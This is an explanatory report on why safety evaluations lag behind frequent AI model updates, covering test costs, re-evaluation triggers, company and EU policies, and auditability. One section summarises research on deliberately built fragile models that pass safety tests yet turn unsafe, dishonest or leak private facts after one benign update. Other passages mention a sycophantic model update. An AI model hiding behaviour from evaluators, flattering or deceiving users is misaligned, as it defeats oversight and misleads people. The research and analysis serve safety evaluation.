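# Safety testing for AI models that are updated faster than full evaluations can run

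## How often deployed models change and how long safety tests take

A deployed AI model is one that people already use, whether in a chat application, in a programming tool or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive replies. Companies keep changing their models after deployment. They announce some changes and give the model a new name, but they make many others under the old name, and users learn of these from release notes or by noticing different replies. For safety testing, an update is any change that can alter what users get from a model, even an edit to a single line of its instructions.

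Testing is slower than updating. A full evaluation is the complete set of safety tests for a model, including those that need specialists or outside organisations. It takes weeks, and its result applies only to the version tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. Freezing keeps the model unchanged between the tests and the release, so the evaluators' report describes the model people use until the next update.

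### What can change under an unchanged name

The most obvious part of a deployed model that can change is its weights, the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into a reply. Pre-training, the first and longest stage, takes months, and companies seldom repeat it. Post-training costs far less. In this stage, developers adjust the weights with example answers and then with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated replies more likely. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing an April 2025 update, reports five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch. Each involved new post-training, many combined several smaller adjustments, and all kept the name GPT-4o.

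A model's replies can also get worse while its weights stay fixed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the software around its models, mainly in Claude Code, its programming assistant. On March 4, the company lowered the default setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. Users found the product less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. On March 26, it changed the code that manages long conversations to discard old reasoning once, after an hour's idleness. A bug discarded it again on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive until a fix on April 10. On April 16, Anthropic added a limit on reply length to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Wider tests later showed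 a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the limit on April 20. Because the three changes affected different users on different dates, together they looked like a vague general decline.

Tools are functions that a model can call as it works, such as a web search or a program that runs code. A new tool lets the same weights do more, so a model that could only describe an attack on a server may now be able to carry it out. Safety filters are separate classifiers that block certain requests or replies, and loosening one gives users access to capabilities the model already had. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two, they differ only in their safeguards, which are stricter on Fable, the version for general use. Anthropic has also retuned Fable's filters since the previous version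 to block fewer harmless requests, and it now lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code.

Faults in the software that handles requests can also change how a deployed model behaves, even when nobody intended to change the model. Routing software decides which server, and sometimes which model, handles a request, and serving software runs the calculation. InfoQ (2025) reported on three faults of this kind at Anthropic in August and September 2025: a routing error, a misconfigured server and a bug in a compiler, the program that translates the model's code for a particular chip. In its worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

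A fixed API name does little to ensure that a model stays the same, because the provider can point the name at a new version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

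Even new named versions arrived about every ten weeks in two of Anthropic's model lines. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and Opus 4.7 on April 16, gaps of 73 and 70 days. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced its successor 69 days later. The three Claude Code changes all came within ten weeks of the release of Opus 4.6.

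### The GPT-4 comparison of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known measurement of how models change while keeping the same name. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. The study is now more than three years old, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. One task asked the models to reason step by step about whether a number is prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version answered only yes or no. The June version of GPT-4 was also less willing to answer sensitive questions, which is the kind of behavior that safety tests measure.

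Some readers of the paper concluded that GPT-4 was becoming less capable. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a capability is what a model can do, while behavior is what it does in response to a particular prompt, and that the paper had measured only behavior. All 500 test numbers in the paper's first version were prime, so a model could get a perfect score by answering "prime" every time. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", with neither really checking for divisors.

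The figures above come from the revised paper, which does include composites, so the objection needs some adjusting. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in a range, including easy ones such as even numbers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors. That probably explains why March GPT-4 looks better in the revised paper than in Narayanan and Kapoor's check. But the revised data support their main point. Without the instruction to reason step by step, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap of 9 points instead of 33, so most of the fall came from the June version ignoring that instruction. James Zou, one of the paper's authors, said in *Scientific American*'s "Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time" that it is very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

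The distinction between a model's capabilities and its behavior matters less for safety testing than it did for news coverage. A refusal rate measures behavior, and a post-training update released in an afternoon can change it while leaving every underlying capability intact.

### Kinds of test, with their durations and costs

According to OpenAI's 2025 account, a new version goes through automated evaluations, hands-on checks by the company's own experts, safety evaluations, and finally a trial with a small number of users before release. OpenAI reserves tests for severe risks, such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, for potentially frontier models. It reserves red-teaming, in which specialists try to provoke harmful behavior, for those models and for risky new products. Under this process, an ordinary update could reach the public without the slowest tests.

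Automated benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that a program or another model marks. They are the fastest kind of test and the only kind with decent public price data, though mostly for capability tests. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *EarlyEval* that one pass of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, cost $715 to $935 across three frontier models in June 2026. A variant that includes images cost $641 to $2,270. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost for one agent on eight benchmarks at only about $800. The choice of model explains much of such differences, because token prices vary more than a hundredfold.

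One pass is weak evidence, however, since an agent (a model that works through many steps on its own) may succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites an agent benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. The same article puts the cost of running nine models through nine benchmarks at $40,000 for one run each and about $320,000 for eight, or some $35,600 per model. A company that ran such an eight-run suite on every weekly update would spend about $1.85 million a year. A large developer could afford this, since the article puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, but most university groups could not. A larger budget does not always make testing faster. MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions,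 allows an agent 24 hours for each, and extra computers cannot shorten an attempt.

Expert spot checks have no published price or standard length. OpenAI's staff call theirs "vibe checks," and the company says they spend significant time on each new model. Anthropic tested its line about reply length internally for several weeks before shipping it, but the line later caused problems.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the most convenient collection of durations for red-teaming and dangerous-capability tests. An AI model compiled it from developers' and testers' own reports, and a person spot-checked it. It leaves out the many models for which nobody disclosed a duration, so readers cannot calculate an industry average from it. Judging by the dates, outside red-teamers had about two and a half months with GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024.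 Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing GPT-5 in 2025, with more than 70 experts.

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a pathogen, break into networks or do AI research on its own. METR, a nonprofit that specialises in testing for autonomous AI research, tested GPT-5 for three weeks and its successor GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk.

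Even a few weeks of testing may give only a rough answer. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Tests are also becoming more expensive. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents show more ability when testers let them use more computing power, so a test that limits computing power may understate what a model can do. Harder cyber tests can also require unpublished software flaws, which the chief executive of one testing company estimates cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

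Outside reviewers can also assess a developer's monitoring, its security and how its staff respond to warnings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four developers over a four-week assessment window, from February 16 to March 16, and was published in May. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 after the window closed but before the report came out. Outside review also comes with conditions. METR (2026) disclosed that it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

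### A trial that outlasted its models

The direct way to test whether a chatbot would help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work is to put people in a laboratory, because success depends on manual skill and equipment as well as on the chatbot's text. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They studied 153 people, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The staff who marked the results did not know who had used a model.

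Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. More of the model users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference wasn't significant either. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40% on the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial is decent evidence against a very large benefit but poor evidence about a moderate one.

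Newer models came out during the trial and again before the paper was published. At the start, participants could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3. The researchers added GPT-5 on August 7, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, with four days left, so the result reflects a changing mix of models. The paper is dated February 18, 2026, which is 237 days after the first session and 180 days after the last. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

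Hong and colleagues acknowledged this by putting "Mid-2025" in the title and advising against reading the result as a worst case for frontier models. A company could not practically repeat the study for each update, since participants alone spent about 22,600 hours on it, based on average attendance. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the finding would still hold if a company later changed its filters, but not if it changed the model's weights.

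### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers complained of having far less time with models before release than they used to, "in some cases just days instead of weeks". Several testers often shared one connection to the model with a cap on requests, and hit the cap before they could run a large test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the voluntary basis of the arrangement, because testers who depend on a company's goodwill for access have to avoid upsetting it.

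The published durations lend this some support. Britain's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behavior, declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. But some testing windows were very short before 2026. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, so the change Axios describes may be that short windows have spread to more testers, rather than that windows have steadily shrunk. In January, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) had already complained in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get little time, limited access and limited information.

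In September, Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reported that the British institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time. Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for replacing the last-minute test with evaluators who work inside the company throughout development, with the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the arrangement but noted that it fell short of the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed one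 of the resulting pilots, which is to last four months, perhaps too far for a definite finding. Working inside a company for longer gives evaluators more time overall, but they still don't get another four weeks to test each update.

### The arithmetic of the backlog

Suppose that a company ships an update every week and that a full evaluation takes four weeks, the period in the EU code. Version 1 goes live and its evaluation starts on day 0. Versions 2, 3 and 4 follow on days 7, 14 and 21. On day 28, version 5 goes live and the evaluators finish their report on version 1, which left service three weeks earlier.

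If an evaluation of version 1 takes time *T* and the model is updated every *u*, the version live when the report arrives is number 1 + *T*/*u*, rounded down. The table applies this formula to some of the published durations, as if each tested model had been updated weekly.

| Test | Time taken | Version live at the end (illustrative) | Source for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 working days | 1 | miclchen |
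| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | 8 days | 2 | miclchen |
| METR, GPT-5 | 3 weeks | 4 | miclchen |
| Minimum period in the EU code | 4 weeks | 5 | miclchen |
| Biology trial, first session to paper | 237 days | 34 | Hong and colleagues |

Cursor, which makes programming software, says it produces a new checkpoint of its model every five hours. At that pace, version 135 would be live after four weeks if each checkpoint reached users.

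A team that evaluates one version at a time can start an evaluation every four weeks, so it covers versions 1, 5, 9 and so on, or 13 of the year's 52. If version 2 introduces a fault and version 3 removes it, no full evaluation covers the faulty version. If the fault persists, the evaluators first encounter it in version 5 and report it on day 56, 49 days after it reached users. They report a fault introduced in version 5 after 28 days. For faults that persist, the detection delay, meaning the time between a harmful change going live and someone recognising it, averages 38.5 days over the four positions in the cycle, assuming the evaluation never misses a fault.

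Four evaluation teams working in rotation could test all 52 versions, at four times the cost of one team, but each report would still arrive 28 days after its version went live. If the company instead held each version back until its report was ready, users would get every update four weeks late, including fixes for faults in the version already in use. With a single team, the company could then release only 13 versions a year.

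Companies that want to update a model weekly therefore run every update through a regression gate, a fast automatic test suite it must pass before reaching users, and save the full evaluation for some updates. They can add four techniques that draw on real use. In shadow deployment, a company runs the new version on real users' inputs without showing them its answers. A canary release sends a small random share of live traffic to the new version so that the company can compare it with the old one. In a staged rollout, the company widens access in steps and sets a condition for moving to the next step. In production monitoring, it continuously measures the live model's behavior using sampled traffic, repeated test prompts and user reports.

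## Deciding which updates need a full evaluation

A company that cannot fully evaluate every update has to choose which ones get a full evaluation. It can use triggers, which are rules for when an update or the passage of time requires one. Companies set triggers in advance because the people deciding on release day may also be the people who want to ship. A trigger can depend on elapsed time, additional computing power used for training, the type of change, or a measured change in behavior. Most current frameworks combine these and let the company judge how large a change must be to require a full evaluation.

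### Four kinds of trigger

A time trigger requires a full evaluation every few months, whatever the company has changed. It needs no measurement, and it picks up changes in the outside world, such as a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) or better software for turning a chatbot into an agent. But a company that updates weekly and runs a full evaluation every six months ships about 26 updates between evaluations, and it can schedule its riskiest change for the week after one.

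A compute trigger requires a full evaluation when the training a model has received since its last one passes a set limit. Developers usually measure effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, so three times the computing power with three times the efficiency counts as a ninefold increase. The trigger catches large training runs but misses edits to a system prompt, a tool or a safety filter, which use no training compute. Training compute has also become a worse guide to capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning have unlocked new capabilities with less training than before. A company can also stay under the limit through distillation, which uses little compute to train a model on a stronger model's answers. Effective compute also depends on the company's own estimate of how much its algorithms have improved.

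Triggers based on the type of change use a list of changes that require a full evaluation, which might include a new tool, a loosened filter or permission for customers to fine-tune the model. Staff can apply the list before running any tests, so this is the fastest kind of trigger. But it depends on somebody knowing that a change has happened. Nobody intended the bug that made Claude Code forgetful, so no list of risky changes would have included it. Staff can also describe a change as milder than it is, or split it into pieces that each look routine.

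A behavior trigger compares a new version's answers with an old version's on the same prompts and fires if they differ by more than a set amount. It can detect changes from any cause, including bugs, but only in behavior the prompts test. Comparing only total scores can also hide a problem. In *SURE*, Han, Jung and Lee point out that an update can raise a model's overall safety score while bringing back failures that an earlier version had suppressed. They propose comparing the two versions prompt by prompt to decide whether to release the update, block it or refer it to a person.

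*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) suggests different requirements for different kinds of change. A large shift in capability or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full evaluation. Drift in a model's responses to a large fixed set of prompts would require new documentation. If a component such as a system prompt or routing rule changed, the company would only have to log and disclose it. This would keep routine edits from overwhelming evaluators. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies could tune their models to the reference prompts while letting behavior on other prompts drift. Rotating the prompts, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

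### Anthropic's change from thresholds to reports

Anthropic used to have numerical triggers for full evaluations. From October 2024, its policy on catastrophic risks called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The interval had previously been three months, which forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive tests and better methods, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This is Anthropic's own account of its reasons, but it is useful evidence that the interval between evaluations can be too short.

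Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, contains neither number. In Section 3.1, Anthropic instead commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication, and covers every model publicly deployed on that date, along with some internal ones. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, although it still issues system cards.

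Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days if either of two things happens. The first is that it publicly deploys a model it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is that it finds an internal model could pose risks, from misalignment or from automating research, that significantly exceed those already analyzed.

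These rules allow a long delay. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report 30 days after its coverage date and the next one six months later, the longest intervals the policy allows. An update that goes live the day after the first coverage date could then be in use for about seven months before Anthropic publishes an analysis of it. If Anthropic replaced the update before the second coverage date, no Risk Report would have to cover it.

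An update that makes a public model less well behaved but no more capable does not meet the off-cycle condition for public models. If Anthropic departs from a safeguard described in a Risk Report, it has to track the change and report it if it is noteworthy, but generally in a later report. Under the policy, staff should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting departures don't significantly increase risk.

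Williams and Freund conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the Risk Reports are a real gain in transparency, partly because they cover internal models and explain why the company decided to proceed. They also note that the system still relies largely on self-reporting. The older rule was more useful for deciding whether to test a particular update, because it set a limit that a team could tell it had passed, whereas a team has to do some testing before it can conclude that a model is "significantly more capable".

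### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed published rules on re-evaluation are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code that providers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models and to systemic risks, meaning severe, large-scale harms. It sets up two levels of testing.

At the lower level, Measure 1.2 has companies run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, such as automated tests that need not meet the standards for a full evaluation. Companies run these at trigger points they choose and justify in advance, which can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power a model uses while answering, or its affordances, including the tools it can use. If the results, monitoring or a serious incident raise concerns, the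 company widens its assessment or carries out a full one.

A full assessment has four steps. The company identifies the risks, analyzes each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before it first puts a model on the market. Under Measure 7.6 it must do so again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable has been "materially undermined". The listed examples are:

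- a condition that the company itself had named as one that would invalidate its case
- a material change in capabilities, propensities or affordances, for instance through post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- new evidence that the earlier tests were misleading, or much better methods of testing

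When a deliberate change to the model triggers a full assessment, the company has to finish it before the change reaches the market. For its most capable models, the company must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report every six months. It may skip that update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model under the Code's criteria. Even under the one-month exception, the more capable model would need its own full assessment before release.

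The weak point is the word "material", for which the Code sets no numerical threshold. A company that ships weekly and needs four weeks for a full assessment would have to abandon its schedule for a month each time it judged a post-training update material. This gives it an incentive to judge every update immaterial.

Companies may also reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". This is sensible when the reused part does not depend on what has changed. If a company tests a model's knowledge of biology with the safety filters off, the result still applies after the filters change. Reusing a result after the model's weights change is much harder to justify.

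### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the US government

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already covers the associated risks. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and significant changes in how people can use an existing one, such as letting them fine-tune it. It also includes "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

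The clause on incremental updates is partly circular, because a company learns of an unexpected increase only by testing for one. Under a footnote, fine-tuned, distilled or compressed versions of a model below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a large gain. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and slower work, such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, is done if the committee asks for it.

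OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties, including those under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the older framework's highest cybersecurity threshold.

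OpenAI's 2026 framework is looser than the Code on updates in two ways. Under the Code, companies run lighter-touch evaluations continuously, while OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run them and lists the release of an updated model as one possible occasion. OpenAI also considers a six-monthly report update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, while the Code's exception also requires that its propensities and affordances have not materially changed. An update that made a model more likely to flatter or deceive users without making it more capable would therefore fall within OpenAI's exception but not the Code's.

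Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction as Anthropic. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the third version (September 2025), the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. As with Anthropic's off-cycle rule, a version that performs equally well but behaves worse does not clearly require an assessment.

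In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, though an October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Outsiders cannot tell which updates the framework covers. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. If "release" means a new named model, none of the five GPT-4o updates that OpenAI shipped under one name would have been covered. If it means every update, a 30-day review could not keep up with weekly releases. If coverage depends on the model's own capabilities, the framework would miss an update that loosens a safety filter.

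### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, faced a similar problem with diagnostic software that manufacturers wanted to keep retraining. A significant change to a device normally requires a new application. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make the future changes described in the plan without applying again.

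A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining an image classifier on pictures from new scanners. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result against fixed acceptance criteria and deliver the update to users. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination. If a modified version fails its criteria, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Any change not on the list goes through the normal process.

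An AI company could write a similar plan for routine updates. It might define a class of post-training runs by their data sources and size, list the tests that each run must pass, and send all other updates to a full evaluation. An outside reviewer would then argue with the company about the limits once, before any particular release depended on them.

The idea only partly transfers to general-purpose models. A device has a stated intended use, and its maker can measure accuracy on that use. A general-purpose model isn't limited in this way, so passing the agreed tests is weaker evidence about everything else it does. One detail of American device law is worth copying. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one that has a plan, it must compare against the version the agency originally reviewed, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a series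 of small approved changes could shift the standard of comparison.

### Whether small updates are safer

In April 2023 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued on Twitter that frequent releases could improve safety. Instead of making rare, major upgrades, he wrote, a company could deploy successive checkpoints of one training run, each slightly better than the last. The reasoning is that if each version differs little from one people already use, its behavior should be easy to predict, any harm should be small, and engineers should be able to find the cause and restore the earlier version. Users and institutions also get time to adapt.

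Frequent releases have some safety advantages. A weekly release contains fewer changes than an annual one, so there are fewer possible causes to check when something goes wrong, and the previous version is still available. A series of checkpoints also gives evaluators more chances to see a dangerous capability emerging, but only if they test them, and a company that releases every week has less time to test each one.

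The argument also assumes that a small change to a model produces a small change in what it does. Anthropic's added line about reply length is a counterexample, and OpenAI concluded from its withdrawn GPT-4o update that no launch is small. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues tested the assumption on safety classifiers that read a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. They shifted the embeddings by about one degree to simulate an update. The classifiers' score on a standard measure of accuracy fell from 85% to 50%, the level of guessing. Average confidence fell by only 14%, and 72% of the errors came with high confidence, so a monitor that flagged low-confidence results would have missed most of them. The shifts were artificial, and a real update might move the embeddings less or in a less harmful direction. Still, the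 experiment shows how updating a model could disable a safety classifier even if the classifier itself hadn't changed.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a company updates its model every week and each update multiplies the rate of some harm by 1.02. After 52 updates, the rate would have risen by a factor of 1.02⁵², or about 2.8, so a harm that began in 1% of test conversations would occur in 2.8% of them by the end of the year.

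Testing each version only against the previous week's would almost certainly miss this drift. Testers would need about 3.9 million conversations from each version to distinguish a rate of 1.00% from one of 1.02%, the change over one week, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need only about 900 from each to distinguish 1.0% from 2.8%, the change since the start of the year.

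The factor of 2.8 assumes that every update raises the rate. If each update were equally likely to raise the rate by 2% or to lower it by the same factor, the typical net change after a year would be only about 15% in either direction. Real updates probably fall between these two cases. Companies deliberately fix some harms, which lowers the rate. But they also train repeatedly toward the same goals, such as user approval, and a harm that accompanies approval will tend to grow each time. A gate that accepts any rise below 5% does not reverse a run of 2% rises.

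### What a test of one version can guarantee about the next

A company that skips a full evaluation because an update is small assumes that the old result still holds for the new version. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, ICML 2026) proves that black-box tests of the old version, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights, cannot guarantee this.

The proof begins with a set *O* of forbidden pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is an output the model must not give for input *x*. A model *f* is statically aligned if *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* for every pair in *O*. An update is one step of gradient descent on a dataset *V*, which changes the weights from θ to θ − α∇*L*(θ; *V*), where *L* is the model's error on *V* and α is the step size. A model is robust to *V* if it stays aligned after this step for every α ≥ 0. According to the theorem, static alignment does not imply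 robustness for any non-empty *O* and *V*, and no black-box test can certify robustness, even with unlimited queries.

Models with different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. Suppose the last stage of a model multiplies its input by two matrices in turn, so that *f*(*x*) = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *A*, replacing *W*₂ with *W*₂*A* and *W*₁ with *A*⁻¹*W*₁ leaves every output unchanged, because *A* and *A*⁻¹ cancel. But training adjusts each matrix by an amount that depends on the other, so the choice of *A* affects the result of the next training step. Bakman and colleagues show how to choose *A* so that one training step on *V* makes the model give a forbidden output.

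An illustrative example with single numbers in place of matrices shows the effect. One model multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 again, while another multiplies it by 0.1 and then by 10. Both return whatever they receive, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Each model then takes one training step of size 0.01 toward returning 0 when it receives 1, with half the squared error as the loss. Both factors in the first model fall to 0.99, so it now returns about 0.98 for that input. In the second model, the factor of 0.1 falls to 0, so it returns 0.

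Most of the formal assumptions are mild. The proof assumes squared error and that only the last two matrices are trained, and it excludes some special cases, such as a model that already makes no errors on *V*. A more important limit is that the choice of *A* depends on the update data and the step size, so every update would ruin some model, but possibly a different one each time. The theorem also gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such models.

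Bakman and colleagues built fragile versions of two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained each version to behave well before any update but badly after one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They then updated the fragile and original models with various harmless data and measured how often each replied safely to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training.

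| Data used for the single update | Original model, safe replies | Fragile model, safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the update) | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| The same Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| Dolly, another set of instructions | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| GSM8K, mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

In other experiments, one training step on the original Alpaca examples made fragile models answer trivia questions dishonestly and reveal all the private facts they had seemed to forget. The mathematics problems had only a small effect, which fits the limit in the proof, since the hidden behavior depended on an update resembling the expected one. The method also failed at the smallest step size tested. When Bakman and colleagues gave Llama more trainable parameters, the amount of behavior it could hide rose roughly in proportion.

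The paper leaves open whether such extreme fragility ever arises without deliberate effort. Its result also concerns predictions, so testers who examine the updated model itself can still find the bad behavior by ordinary means. For triggers, a clean result on version 1 therefore does not justify skipping the fast tests on version 2, however harmless the new training data look. Version 2 also needs its own evidence on anything the fast tests do not cover.

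### Whether outsiders can check

To check whether a company has followed its triggers, an outsider must first know which version the company evaluated and which one it now serves. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, also from ICML 2026, reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six companies that host models. A provider had a full chain of custody if it named the exact version it evaluated, showed users through the API which version was answering, and explained when a change in behavior leads to re-evaluation or narrows earlier safety claims. None of the 13 did all three. The audit also ran four small tests on live systems, including one that repeated fixed prompts for 30 days, and found that behavior could vary with time, language and the server. Outsiders could not tell what caused the variation because they could not link the served model to an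 evaluated version.

Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar result in a separate audit of nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, so a lack of testing does not explain the gap. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could call, and it earned partial credit because some of its dangerous-capability figures were the highest across several internal versions. No developer gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the safety report, and only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months.

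Better records are technically possible. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with a hash (a short code computed from its contents), so an evaluator can check later whether anything has changed. The developer of a closed model could publish a similar hash for its weights, system prompt and filters without revealing them, though outsiders would still have to trust that the hash matched what was running.

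### Counting from the last full evaluation

The drift in the 52-update example goes unnoticed because each version is compared only with the one before it. A better rule is to keep the last fully evaluated version as a fixed reference and compare every update with it. The company stores that version in working order, with its system prompt, tools and filters, so that it can run the stored version and the update on the same prompts with the same grader (the model or classifier that labels the replies). A full evaluation is due when any of the following limits is reached. The numbers are illustrative, and a company would have to set its own.

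| Change since the last full evaluation | Illustrative limit | What happens to releases |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 months | Updates continue during the evaluation |
| Training compute, all updates added together | Half the post-training compute of the reference version | The update that crosses the limit waits |
| Type of change | Any loosened filter, new tool that can act outside the conversation, or permission to fine-tune | The change waits |
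| Measured behavior | Any kind of harm at 1.25 times the reference rate, or a capability score at a preset alert level | The update waits, and the previous version stays live |

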